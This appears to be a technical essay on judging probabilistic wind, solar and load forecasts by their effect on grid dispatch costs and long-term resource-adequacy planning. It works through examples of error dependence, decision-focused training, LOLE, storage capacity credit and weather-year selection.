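A forecast that passes every joint test saves an operator nothing if it leads to the same schedule as a worse forecast would have. Forecast quality is how well the forecast distribution agrees with what happens, while forecast value is the cost a user saves by acting on the forecast. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a physics-based one on several weather-dependent decisions. Better forecast scores did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks.

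### Scheduling against scenarios

In stochastic dispatch, the operator chooses a schedule now and corrects it later, when the actual wind and solar output becomes clear. With *S* equally likely scenarios, the best schedule *g* minimises

cost of *g* + (1/*S*) Σₛ (cost of correcting *g* in scenario *s*).

Suppose farms A and B are in different zones, and demand in each zone is 100 MW for one hour. Each farm again produces 20, 40, 60 or 80 MW with equal probability. Energy from other plants costs £25/MWh if the operator schedules it in advance. Each MWh of shortfall costs £80, and surplus energy is worth nothing.

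If no line connects the zones, the cheapest choice is to schedule 60 MW from other plants in each, which costs an average of £3,800 for the two zones together. Dependence between the farms does not change this average, because each zone's cost depends only on its own farm.

If a large enough line connects the farms, only their total output matters. The next table shows what happens when the farms' output really rises and falls together but the operator may assume otherwise.

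| Operator's assumption | Other plants scheduled (MW) | Average cost the operator expects | Actual average cost | Expected chance of a shortfall of 40 MW or more | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms rise and fall together | 120 | £3,800 | £3,800 | 25% | 25% |
| Farms are independent | 120 | £3,400 | £3,800 | 6% | 25% |
| One rises as the other falls | 100 | £2,500 | £4,100 | 0% | 25% |

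The operator schedules the same 120 MW whether it uses the right forecast or wrongly assumes independence, so the mistake adds no cost here. But an operator who assumes independence expects a large shortfall in one hour out of 16, when the actual rate is one hour in four. Comparing average costs would not reveal this error.

### Removing only the dependence

Manoharan used public data from European grids to measure the value of modelling dependence. One of these grids had nine zones, most of them whole countries such as Germany, France and Poland. The model let trade use only 10% of each line's physical capacity, so lines between zones were full in 67–69% of hours.

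The forecast for each zone was its output in the previous hour, with a spread taken from past errors. To make a set of 20 scenarios, the program drew 20 past hours and used the errors of all zones from each hour. The control set used the same errors but shuffled them separately in each zone, so only the dependence between zones changed. Stochastic dispatch then used each set to choose a schedule, and Manoharan compared the costs of the two schedules given the actual output.

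Manoharan decided in advance that modelling dependence would matter in practice if it saved at least 1% of dispatch cost and also cut wasted renewable output by at least half a percentage point. In an earlier trial with artificially extreme dependence, the saving was around 4%. Real forecast errors in different zones typically have correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3, so Manoharan expected a smaller saving with real data.

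Modelling dependence lowered operating costs by at most 0.64% across ten test cases. That saving occurred with three times today's renewable output and forecast errors inflated to eight times their historical size. With errors of realistic size, the saving never exceeded 0.5%. Wasted output hardly changed in any of the ten cases. The saving was statistically distinguishable from zero in seven of them, so modelling dependence probably has some value in this model, though not much.

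Twenty scenarios may be too few to represent rare combinations of errors, which could hide some of the benefit, so Manoharan repeated the most extreme case with up to 200. The saving fell from 0.64% with 20 scenarios to 0.47% with 50, 0.34% with 100 and 0.21% with 200, by which point the confidence interval included zero. Changing the share of line capacity available for trade from 5% to 20% didn't produce a larger saving either.

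Another version scheduled four hours together, limited how fast plants could change output, and kept 10% of each zone's plant capacity free. The saving in the extreme case was 0.41%. This version drew the errors for each hour separately, so it didn't test the effect of dependence between hours, which matters for ramps and batteries.

Manoharan also replaced the historical dependence with a Gaussian copula fitted to the same errors. The table shows the saving compared with assuming independence. (The last row comes from a repeat of the extreme case, which is why its first figure is 0.65% and not 0.64%.)

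| Renewable output | Size of errors | Historical dependence | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Historical | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 2 times today's | Historical | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| 3 times today's | Historical | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 3 times today's | 8 times historical | 0.65% | −0.90% |

In the extreme case, the copula did worse than assuming independence. Manoharan tentatively attributes this to the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, which means it represents poorly the hours when several zones fall short together. The loss appears in only one of the four cases, and its confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 1.78%, so the result supports testing copulas under stress rather than avoiding them.

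### Training a forecast on cost

Decision-focused training adjusts a forecasting model to lower the cost of the resulting decisions rather than to improve a forecast score. In Manoharan's version, a neural network forecasts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each zone's renewable output, and the operator plans on receiving μ − σ. The program solves the dispatch problem and adds a penalty of 80 for each MWh of shortfall and 5 for each MWh of surplus, in the model's own cost units. It then calculates how a small change in each forecast would change the total cost, and adjusts the network to reduce that cost.

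Decision-focused training cut costs by 2.8% on a grid of four German zones and by 3.3% on the nine-zone grid, compared with training the same network on the energy score. The nine-zone saving rose to 5.2% with twice the renewable output, and fell from 3.3% to 2.8% when the shortfall penalty doubled to 160. Decision-focused training took roughly 5 to 40 times as long, and on the German grid it produced an energy score 18.5% worse than the baseline's.

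Some of the saving may come from correcting the decision rule. Manoharan fixed the safety margin at one standard deviation, which for a normal distribution means relying on the 16% quantile. Suppose the true distribution is normal with a mean of 50 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW, but the operator would minimise costs by relying on the 5% quantile, 33.6 MW. With an accurate forecast, the one-standard-deviation rule leads the operator to count on 40 MW. A network trained on cost can output a standard deviation of 16.4 MW, which is wrong but leads the operator to count on 33.6 MW. The operator could have got the same saving by keeping the accurate forecast and widening the margin to 1.64 standard deviations.

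This also means that comparing the 2.8–5.2% with the 0.64% doesn't show that training matters several times more than dependence. Stochastic dispatch could produce any schedule in the dependence test, while the baseline in the training test was limited to a fixed margin that may have been wrong for the costs.

Manoharan also trained the German model on a mixture of cost and energy score. As the weight on the energy score rose from 0 to 1, the score improved by 12%, from 4.41 to 3.87, while the average cost changed by less than 0.1%, with no trend. This is only weak evidence that better forecasts have no value. Training had already reduced the cost in all of these models, including the one with the worst energy score, so there may have been little left to save. The rule μ − σ also ignores dependence, so any improvement in modelling dependence couldn't have changed the decisions. The result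 comes from one training run at each weight, without a significance test.

### A test that includes reserve

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, found much larger savings from joint forecasts. They scaled demand data from different parts of one city in southern China to fit a standard test network with 11 points of demand. Demand in these parts of the city is strongly correlated.

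The dispatch has two stages. The day before, the operator schedules plants and buys reserve for each hour. On the day, plants can depart from the schedule only as far as the reserve allows. If that isn't enough, the operator has to disconnect customers or discard surplus energy. To allow for errors in the scenarios, the program uses distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the cost under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the scenarios.

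Zhou and colleagues used three kinds of generative model, training 11 separate forecasting models and one joint model of each kind. Both cost columns below are for models with decision-focused training. With perfect forecasts, the cost would have been $311,305, so any cost above that is due to forecast error. The last two columns are calculated from their cost figures.

| Generative model | Cost with separate forecasts | Cost with a joint forecast | Saving | Share of forecast-error cost removed |
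|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | $372,934 | $351,629 | 5.7% | 35% |
| GAN | $371,986 | $354,190 | 4.8% | 29% |
| Diffusion | $366,766 | $357,833 | 2.4% | 16% |

Modelling dependence could plausibly lower operating costs. Zhou and colleagues combined the separate forecasts as if they were independent. If 11 equal loads have forecast errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the total error has three times the standard deviation that independence implies, so an operator who assumes independence would buy far too little reserve.

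Joint forecasting saved more in this study than decision-focused training did. The 0.80–2.02% saving in the paper's abstract is how much decision-focused training saved over accuracy-oriented training, as a share of the perfect-forecast cost. Manoharan gives the contribution of joint forecasting in this study as 0.34–1.66 percentage points, but those figures match how much more decision-focused training saved with joint models than with separate ones.

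Manoharan rightly objects that the joint models may also have had better marginal forecasts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that joint modelling improved marginal accuracy. The improvement they measured was slight, which suggests that it doesn't explain the whole saving. But their comparison stopped at the 10% and 90% quantiles, and reserve depends on more extreme outcomes. Of the three models, the diffusion model had the lowest cost with separate forecasts and the highest with joint ones, which is hard to explain by dependence alone.

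The 2.4–5.7% is the combined effect of dependence and any change in the marginal forecasts. Shuffling each site's values separately across the joint model's scenarios and running the dispatch again would distinguish the two effects, but nobody has done this yet.

The size of a percentage saving depends on its base. In the table, the same saving is 5.7% of total cost and 35% of the cost that better forecasts could have avoided. Manoharan reports savings only as a share of total dispatch cost, most of which may be for fuel that the system would burn even with perfect forecasts.

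Wen and Pinson studied eight wind farms in New York State that sold their output jointly, using forecasts that had first been made consistent with each other. The best method of doing this had an energy score 62% lower than the simplest (156 MW compared with 415 MW), but total profit was only about 4% higher. However, much of the total profit is payment for energy that the farms would have produced whatever the forecast was. The marginal forecasts also differed between the methods, so this study isn't a clean test of dependence either.

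### Limits on risk

Some scheduling programs set a maximum probability for a shortfall or an overloaded line, rather than putting a price on every shortfall. Engineers call this limit a chance constraint. Dependence then directly affects how much reserve the program schedules.

In *Analytical Solution for Stochastic Unit Commitment Considering Wind Power Uncertainty* (2019), the cost of the schedule rose steadily as the correlation between three wind farms' errors increased from −0.4 to 0.4. The errors cancelled less at higher correlations, so the schedule needed more reserve and more spare line capacity.

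Modelling the correlation does not necessarily save money. Correlated errors make a system more expensive to run safely, and an operator who ignores the correlation may spend less. Suppose the three farms have normally distributed errors of equal variance, with a correlation of 0.4. If the operator assumes independence and sizes reserve for a 5% chance of shortfall, the reserve will fall short in 11% of hours. The forecast without dependence will look cheaper unless the test puts a high enough price on those shortfalls.

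*Bridging probabilistic forecasts and power system optimization considering uncertainty* (Ding, 2023) studies microgrids, which are small local networks with their own solar power, selling reserve to the main grid. If several deliver less than they promised in the same hour, the grid may have to disconnect customers. Ding therefore uses a joint chance constraint, which limits the risk for the whole group, and adjusts each microgrid's permitted failure rate as the correlation between the microgrids changes.

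Suppose each of 14 microgrids, the largest number Ding simulated, fails to deliver in 1% of hours. If the failures are independent, at least one microgrid fails in 13% of hours, but all 14 almost never fail together. If the failures always coincide, the operator loses all 14 in 1% of hours and none the rest of the time. The two cases call for different amounts of backup, even though each microgrid fails equally often in both.

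The same correlation between forecast errors can raise the risk on one power line and lower it on another. *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment* (2025) models the Texas grid with forecasts of how much current each line can carry, which depends on the weather because wind cools the wires. One line was at risk when a shortage of wind power coincided with a forecast that overstated the line's capacity. Another was at risk when a surplus of wind power heated it. When the forecasts for wind power and line capacity tended to be too high together, the risk rose on the first line and fell on the second.

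The Texas model also requires 5 GW of reserve, based on the 95% level of wind forecast errors in 2022. This figure already reflects the dependence between farms, but it can't show which lines are at risk.

### Small savings and poor coverage

Savings were near zero in Manoharan's test, while in the solar results of Moradi and colleagues, assuming independence made the intervals for regional totals far too narrow. These findings can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The following explanation is inferred from how the tests differ, and no study has tested it directly.

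The most important difference is probably the size of the units. Moradi and colleagues combined hundreds of individual solar sites. Manoharan's zones are already large totals, so the spread of Germany's errors includes the tendency of forecasts for German wind farms to err in the same direction. Shuffling errors between countries preserves this dependence within each country.

The remaining dependence is weak, and with few zones it increases the total error less than it would across many sites. With nine equal zones and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total error is 1.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. With 751 equal sites and a correlation of only 0.12, the ratio is 9.5. If the errors are normal, a 90% interval that assumes independence would cover about 69% of outcomes in the first case and 14% in the second.

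The forecasts were also made only an hour ahead. Day-ahead errors tend to be correlated over longer distances. Inflating the hour-ahead errors eightfold didn't make them more correlated, so even the most extreme case didn't resemble a bad day-ahead forecast.

Another difference is what the operator could do with the information. In Manoharan's dispatch, the operator didn't choose how much reserve to buy, and the four-hour version fixed the spare capacity at 10%. Because the lines were often full, each zone also had to cover many of its own errors, as in the example without a line, where dependence doesn't affect average cost.

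Average cost reveals little about rare shortages. In Manoharan's extreme case, raising the penalty for unserved demand from 1,000 to 9,000 per MWh changed the saving from modelling dependence by less than 0.001 percentage points. The schedules with and without dependence must therefore have left almost the same amount of demand unserved, and probably very little.

If better modelling of dependence prevented one shortage every ten years that costs as much as 500 ordinary hours, it would save about 0.6% of total cost. But a test of 900 random hours would have only about a 1% chance of including such a shortage. An average correlation may also describe the shortage poorly. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) argues that wind, solar and demand can move together differently during a shortage than they do on average.

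Manoharan's result is good evidence that a better model of dependence isn't worth much for hourly dispatch between a few large zones, but it is weak evidence about combining hundreds of plants, buying reserve a day ahead or preventing blackouts.

### Should decision cost replace joint scores?

Manoharan recommends that operators and forecast vendors judge models of dependence by the cost of the resulting decisions. This has an obvious appeal, because an operator pays for fuel and shortages, not for a poor energy score. It also has some support in theory. Let *a*(*F*) be the cheapest decision if forecast *F* is right, and *C* the cost of a decision given the outcome *Y*. If the true distribution is *Q*, then

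E[*C*(*a*(*Q*), *Y*)] ≤ E[*C*(*a*(*F*), *Y*)] for every forecast *F*,

because *a*(*Q*) is by definition the cheapest decision under *Q*. Decision cost is therefore a proper score, provided that the user always makes the best decision for the forecast. With a fixed rule such as μ − σ, the guarantee disappears, and a dishonest forecast can beat the true one.

Even with the best decisions, the score isn't strictly proper, because the forecast that assumed independence tied with the true one in the example of two connected zones. Ties also arise in Hirsch and Ziel's battery example, where a schedule's expected profit depends only on the average price in each hour. A trader who cares only about expected profit therefore needs no information about dependence, or even about uncertainty.

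A trader who wants to avoid bad days needs to model dependence. Hirsch and Ziel made price forecasts with and without correlation between hours. The marginals were identical, so the CRPS was the same, but including correlation improved the energy score by 3.5% and one version of the variogram score by 21%. They then scheduled batteries to maximise the average profit over the worst 10% of scenarios. For a four-hour battery with two cycles a day, profits fell below the forecast's 10% threshold 12 percentage points too often without correlation and 6 points too often with it.

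The forecast that earned the most at that level of caution was a simpler one, but its profits fell below the threshold 22 or 23 percentage points too often. A trader who chose it on profit alone would have taken much more risk than intended.

Relying on decision cost is harder to justify when a forecast has many users. Within one operator, different staff may use the same forecast to buy reserve, check lines and decide when plants can close for maintenance. In the earlier example of training on cost, the network's forecast had a standard deviation of 16.4 MW instead of 10 MW because that suited one dispatch rule. Its 90% interval, 23 to 77 MW, would actually cover over 99% of outcomes, so anyone else who used it might have bought unnecessary reserve.

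The cost of errors also changes. If the price of shortfalls jumps, a user with a calibrated distribution can use the newsvendor rule to choose a different quantile, while a model trained on the old price may need retraining. Changing the equipment can also change the cost of errors. Hirsch and Ziel give examples of forecasts that are perfect for a one-hour battery, because they identify the cheapest and most expensive hours, but lead to poor schedules for a four-hour one.

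If a forecast serves a single, stable task, decision cost can reasonably be the deciding criterion, and training on cost may be worthwhile. A forecast that several teams share should first do well on proper scores, including joint ones. Hirsch and Ziel recommend combining proper scores with checks on the decisions and measures of economic performance. For grid operators, those checks should include the number and size of shortages as well as the average cost. If a forecast improves the joint scores but leaves the cost unchanged, the operator should check whether the scheduling rule can respond to dependence.

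## How forecasts are judged in long-term system planning

While an operator schedules tomorrow's power stations from an existing fleet, a planner has to decide whether the fleet of 2035 will be large enough. No weather forecast reaches that far, so the planner estimates how often the future system would run short across the range of weather it could face. ESIG's *Redefining Resource Adequacy for Modern Power Systems* (2021) defines the goal, resource adequacy, as having enough resources to meet future load while accounting for uncertainty.

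Shortages are so rare that planners can seldom compare their predictions with what happened, and most of their evidence comes from simulation. If they combine load, wind and solar incorrectly in a simulation, they may never find out from real events.

### Counting shortages in simulated years

The planner takes one year of weather, calculates what load, wind and solar output would be on the future system, draws random power station failures, and records every hour in which supply falls short. Repeating this for many weather years gives results like these, from an invented system:

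| Simulated year | Days with a shortage | Hours short | Energy not supplied (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 600 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 6,000 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2 | 1,320 |

Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the average number of days per year with a shortage, here 0.6. Some planners count hours instead, which gives 2 hours a year. Expected unserved energy is the average energy that customers want but don't get, here 1,320 MWh a year. A common North American standard is a LOLE of 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. European standards are set in hours.

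As *Relationship between Loss of Load Expectation and Frequency of Load Loss Events* (2026) points out, LOLE does not measure how large a shortage is or how long it lasts. Year 5 has twice as many shortage days as year 3 but ten times the unserved energy. Year 5 also accounts for 91% of the total unserved energy, and without it the average would be 150 MWh.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, runs the largest exercise of this kind. Its *European Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025) combines 36 weather scenarios with 15 random sets of failures each, giving 540 simulated years for every future year it studies. To decide whether 540 is enough, ENTSO-E divides the standard error of the average unserved energy by the average itself and checks whether the ratio stabilises. This formula treats all the runs as independent, although each group of 15 shares the same weather.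 Adding more failure draws therefore makes the average look more certain without adding any new weather.

The simulation also assumes that everyone knows the year's weather and failures in advance, so storage operators always save energy for the hours when it is most needed. This probably makes shortages look rarer than they would be.

### Capacity credit

A 1,000 MW wind farm can't replace a 1,000 MW gas plant, so planners give it a capacity credit, the share of its capacity that they count towards adequacy. The usual basis is effective load-carrying capability:

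1. Simulate the system without the wind farm, and adjust the load until LOLE is exactly at the standard.
2. Add the wind farm, which lowers LOLE.
3. Raise the load by the same number of megawatts in every hour until LOLE is back at the standard.
4. Divide that increase by the farm's capacity.

If the system can serve 150 MW more load with the farm than without it, the credit is 15%. A variant calculates the always-available capacity that would give the same LOLE as the farm.

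The credit depends on output in the hours when the system is close to running short, which may not be the hours of highest load. Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, a regional notice about a national report, puts the greatest summer risk in Texas at 9 p.m. and finds no deficiency at the traditional afternoon peak. Another solar plant by itself would therefore receive little credit there, even if it ran at full output every hot afternoon.

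Planners credit batteries with only part of their capacity because batteries can run out of charge. PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, credited four-hour storage at 50% of its capacity for 2026/27 and ten-hour storage at 72%. According to Philip Hanser in *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage*, PJM attributes these ratings to winter risk periods that last for hours and leave batteries no chance to recharge.

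### Why everything must come from the same weather

Suppose a future system has 200 critical hours a year. Load is extreme in 10% of them, wind is very low in 10%, and shortages occur in the hours when both happen. If the two are independent, shortages occur in 1% of critical hours (0.1 × 0.1), or 2 hours a year. If wind is very low in 40% of the extreme-load hours, shortages occur in 4% of critical hours (0.1 × 0.4), or 8 hours a year.

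| | Independent | Low wind in 40% of extreme-load hours |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hours with extreme load | 10% | 10% |
| Critical hours with very low wind | 10% | 10% |
| LOLE (hours per year) | 2 | 8 |
| Unserved energy if each shortage is 500 MW (MWh per year) | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Under a standard of three hours a year, the system passes in the first case and fails in the second.

A planner who combines one year's load with another year's wind unintentionally repeats the shuffling test from the earlier sections and gets something close to the first column. Matching January with January keeps the seasons and the time of day aligned, but it pairs the load from a cold, still week with the wind from the same week of a different year, which can understate the risk. For solar, the error can go the other way. Hot, sunny weather raises both air-conditioning demand and solar output, so pairing a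 hot afternoon's load with another year's clouds overstates the risk.

Subtracting an average renewable profile from the load causes a similar error. Suppose load is 900 MW, other plants can supply 700 MW, and the wind fleet produces 100 or 500 MW with equal probability. Subtracting the average of 300 MW leaves 600 MW, which the other plants can supply, but the system is actually 100 MW short half the time. Hanser writes that this shortcut is common in screening studies and that some capacity-credit filings rely on it. The mistake is hard to find because the software calculates correctly from a bad input. In Hanser's test on Spanish data, a planner using the shortcut would have put the risk at one in a thousand when it was many times that.

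California's blackouts of 14 and 15 August 2020 show why the combination of load and solar output matters more than load alone. The blackouts came in the early evening, as solar output fell, rather than at the afternoon peak in demand. Demand was higher on 17 and 18 August than on the 14th, but there were no blackouts on those days.

#### Failures and imports

Power stations fail more often in extreme weather, so planners have to simulate their failures using the same weather as for wind, solar and load. Suppose a plant is out of service 25% of the time in severe cold, which makes up a tenth of all hours, and 5% of the time in all other hours. Its average outage rate is 7%. A planner who applies 7% to every hour expects two such plants to be out together 0.5% of the time. In severe cold, when load peaks, the true figure is 6.3%, about 13 times as high.

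The remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each kind of weather *w* and then average:

P(shortage) = Σ P(*w*) × P(available capacity < net load, given *w*).

Planners can more reasonably treat failures as independent within one kind of weather, but they need good data on how failures depend on temperature. *Stochastic Capacity Accreditation* (2026) cites a model by Murphy, Sowell and Apt that estimates this dependence.

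ENTSO-E only partly accounts for the joint effects of weather. Each of its weather scenarios is a consistent set of demand, wind, solar and hydropower data. But it assigns each generating unit a single failure percentage for the whole year, so modelled random failures are no more likely in a deep freeze than in May. Hanser notes that cold caused the Texas emergencies of 2011 and 2021 by raising demand, freezing plants and cutting gas supply at the same time.

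*Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy unavailable because of plant failures in North America rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas. These annual totals don't show how much of the increase came in hours when supply was tight.

Imports raise the same problem, because a neighbouring system in the same heatwave may have no spare power to sell. NERC's *Record Load Growth, High Temperatures Expected to Strain Grid This Summer* (2025) lists wide-area heat that disrupts both transfers and generators among the conditions that could leave operators short of supply.

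Planners need consistent temperature, wind and sunlight data for the same hours at every plant, including plants that don't exist yet. ESIG (2023) argues that the weather at each plant will increasingly determine how much generation is available. In *Techno-Economic Planning of Spatially-Resolved Battery Storage Systems in Renewable-Dominant Grids*, Ahmadi, Kabir and colleagues (2025) kept load and weather data from 1980 to 2019 together when they planned batteries for New York State. They criticise earlier work that ignored how load and renewable output vary together, because it prepares for average conditions rather than extreme ones.

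### Long spells of low wind and sun

Germans call a dark, windless spell a *Dunkelflaute*. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (Strnad, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a period in which combined wind and solar output averages less than 6% of capacity over 48 hours. Most occur between November and January. A week-long spell in November 2024 cut renewables to 30% of German supply and drove power prices to €145/MWh, compared with an average of about €40.

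In a system with storage, the timing of hours when supply is short matters as well as their number. A battery can cover ten such evenings spread over a winter but run out on the second of two in a row. Hanser tested this with hourly load, wind and solar records from Spain for 2015–2018. The simulation scaled wind and solar up to about 90% of annual demand and added 26 GW of conventional plants and 12 GW of storage. For each storage duration, Hanser found the always-available "firm" capacity that would give the same loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), then compared the unserved energy in the two cases.

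| Storage duration | Capacity credit | LOLE (days per year) | Unserved energy with storage (GWh per year) | Unserved energy with equivalent firm capacity (GWh per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 4.25 | 55.7 | 17.9 |
| 4 hours | 73% | 0.94 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 hours | 97% | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 16 hours | 100% | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A four-hour battery and its firm equivalent have the same number of shortage days, but the battery leaves over four times as much energy unserved. This is because the battery covers none of the deficit once it is empty, while firm capacity keeps supplying power up to its rating. When Hanser added enough backup to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, the ratio of unserved energy rose to 9.7. A planner who used only LOLE would miss this difference, because LOLE counts shortage days and not the energy unserved.

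The length of a spell is a poor guide to how much storage it requires. The worst one in the Spanish record, in December 2016, lasted for days, but some sun returned each day and partly refilled the storage, so storage did not have to cover the whole spell. The most energy it had to deliver before it could recover was 76 GWh, or 6.3 hours at full power, if conventional plants were available at their average rate. When plants failed at random, this amount ranged from 49 to 143 GWh. Sixteen hours of storage was enough in every run.

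These figures come from an invented fleet and only four years of weather. Hanser ran 200 sets of random failures but says the error from having so few winters, which was not measured, is probably larger than the error from the failures.

A bad year can also follow another bad year. *The Liquid Buffer* (2025) criticises research on energy droughts for stopping at one year, partly because many studies run each weather year separately and so can't show storage that is already depleted when winter starts. Its model covers up to 51,840 climate years implicitly but simulates only 32 representative months in full.

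### Judging a model when there are few shortages

Planners usually cannot backtest forecasts against real shortages, and even simulated shortages depend on a few bad winters. If a type of severe winter comes once in 20 years on average, and winters are independent, a 4-year record has an 81% chance of missing it. The chance is 16% for a 36-year record and about 1% for an 85-year record.

Resampling shows how much the estimated risk depends on which years are in the record. *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* (2019) draws whole seasons at random from seven years of data, with repeats allowed, to see how much the long-run metrics vary. If the five simulated years in the earlier table are resampled in the same way, about a third of the draws leave out year 5. Those draws give at most 600 MWh of unserved energy a year, compared with the original estimate of 1,320 MWh,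 while draws that include year 5 several times give several thousand. Extreme value theory can smooth the estimate by fitting a curve to the highest observed values, but it can't reveal a type of winter that is missing from the record.

A simpler check is to design the system on one year and run it through another. *Importance subsampling* (2019) did this for weather from 1980 to 2015 and found that a system designed on 2004 data failed to meet demand for 93 hours under 2010 conditions and for 30 hours in an average year. In *Efficient quantification of the impact of demand and weather uncertainty* (2019), the cheapest design had 15 GW of wind at one location with 1982 data and 92 GW with 1986 data. When results depend this much on the choice of year, a design based on a single year is not very reliable.

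#### Modelled and metered output

Planners rarely have decades of metered output from the fleet they want to study, so they calculate it from past weather. They can test the calculation on existing plants. *Data challenges in estimating the capacity value of solar photovoltaics* questions solar capacity credits based only on modelled sunlight, including some from the same researchers' earlier work.

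*Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?* (Karkossa, Grochowicz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of these calculations. It uses 85 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, and varies one choice at a time for 33 European countries. The choices include how wind speeds are corrected, turbine height and type, and the losses when one turbine shelters another.

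Correcting the wind speeds raised average modelled onshore output in Spain and Italy by about 8 percentage points of capacity, bringing it closer to historical figures. It also raised output in Denmark and Germany, where the uncorrected model's estimates were already too high. A method that works well in one country can therefore work badly in another. The historical figures are also imperfect, because they include hours when plants were ordered to reduce output and because sources disagree about installed capacity.

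Annual averages can also hide errors in the season that matters. In Denmark, correcting the sunlight data lowered estimated average solar output by 8.9% over the year, but one version of the correction lowered it by up to 28% in winter.

The modelling choices in the weather-to-power calculation barely changed how often low-wind and low-sun spells occurred or when the system was under stress, but they did change how much electricity the plants delivered during those spells. This shifted the capacity that a net-zero European system would need by up to 480 GW, about as much as the difference between the most critical weather years. Counting the spells would therefore be a poor test of the calculation, since two versions with the same count can give capacity needs that differ by hundreds of gigawatts.

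#### Joint extremes

As the shortage example suggests, a direct check is to compare how often wind is very low during hours of extreme load in the metered record and in the model. If the share is 40% in the record and 15% in the model, the model will understate LOLE even if its load and wind are each right separately. The event checks described earlier for operational forecasts also work here, but with the same limit that one week-long cold spell may supply most of the extreme hours in a decade.

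A strong average correlation between sites does not show how their output moves together in extreme hours. In California, a single shared pattern accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in output across 13 solar sites and more than half across 40 wind sites. Hanser, who cites these figures, notes that they describe ordinary hours, not the tails.

#### Old load forecasts

Long-term load forecasts can be backtested because every year has an actual peak to compare with the forecast. The test has to separate errors caused by weather from other errors. Suppose a planner in 2020 forecast a 2025 peak of 50 GW in normal weather, and the actual peak was 53 GW in a heatwave. If rerunning the 2020 model with the actual temperatures gives 52 GW, heat explains 2 GW of the error. The other 1 GW comes from wrong assumptions about customers, or from a model that underestimates how demand responds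 to heat.

Ten annual forecasts, each made five years ahead, give far fewer than ten independent tests, because one unexpected recession can cause errors in five of them. Even if the ten tests were independent, there would be a 35% chance that no actual peak exceeded the 90% quantile of a correct forecast. A record with no such peaks is therefore weak evidence that the quantile is high enough.

### Choosing weather years and generating new ones

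Detailed models of a power system are slow, so planners can run them on only a small part of the available weather data. ENTSO-E's climate database has 2,064 simulated future years. For its 2025 assessment, ENTSO-E took 12 consecutive years from each of three climate models, giving 36 scenarios. It used only three of these for the step that decides which plants investors would build or close.

The selected years should preserve the joint distribution of load, wind, solar and hydropower. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (van Duinen, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a sliced Wasserstein distance. The method draws random weights for the variables, computes the weighted sum for every day in the selected years and in the full set, and measures the distance between the two distributions of sums. It then combines the results over many choices of weights. This is similar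 to the energy score, which also averages over every possible weighted sum. The paper calculates the distance separately for winter and summer and keeps the larger value, so that a windy summer can't make up for missing calm winters.

A search then looks for the set of years with the smallest distance, out of about 10³⁴ ways to choose 30 years from 180. The sets it found were roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times more representative than those from ENTSO-E's practice, and as representative as random sets four to five times their size.

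Van Duinen and colleagues compared the methods using the same distance that the search minimised, which favours the search. That distance treats each season's days as an unordered collection, so it doesn't directly measure whether calm days come in runs. Choosing complete years preserves the order of the days within each year, whereas the older practice of building a "typical" year from months of different years creates artificial jumps that disrupt the modelling of storage and reservoirs. A set that represents the climate well overall may still leave out the worst winter, so a planner could use the set for average results and add known bad winters as separate stress tests.

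#### AI-generated weather

Climate models produce many years of weather, but typically on a grid of about 100 km, which is too coarse for wind farms. Strnad and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on ERA5 to fill in the detail. It jointly generates six-hourly maps of wind, temperature and sunlight that agree with the coarse climate simulation.

They first tested the method by comparing its output with the original fine-scale ERA5 data. They included the lowest 5% of two-day average output in November to January to check wind and solar jointly in the season when most *Dunkelflauten* occur. Simulated climate years don't correspond to real ones, so for the simulations they compared ten-year averages and variability over 1980–2014. For the rest of the century, the average across the climate models showed little change in how often German *Dunkelflauten* occur or how long they last.

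This is useful evidence about wind and solar, but calculating loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) also requires load and plant failures based on the same generated weather. Strnad and colleagues also generate temperature, so a planner could use it to calculate load and check how often cold weather coincides with low wind. Six-hour steps are too coarse to show whether a battery lasts through the evening.

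Generating more years doesn't add evidence about rare combinations. If the training data contain three severe spells of cold and calm, the model learns how the two combine from those three spells, whether it generates a hundred years or a million. A useful test is to leave a known bad winter out of the training data and see whether the model ever produces anything like it. The model's tail dependence deserves particular attention because it largely determines the number of shortages.

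*Beyond the Norm* (2025) surveys GANs and similar models that generate extreme wind, solar and load scenarios for stress tests. A set with too many extremes can't be used directly to calculate LOLE. If 20% of the generated days are extreme but only 1% of real days are, each extreme day should get a weight of 0.01/0.2, or 0.05, in the average.

### Data centres and other unknowns

A planner can run 85 weather years and still get the wrong answer if all of them assume the wrong demand. The main concern in NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* is that new power plants won't keep pace with demand from data centres and other large customers. According to Utility Dive, the assessment forecasts that North American summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centres. That is over 69% more growth than the previous year's assessment forecast, which implies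 an earlier figure of about 132 GW, and weather can't explain a revision of about 90 GW in one year.

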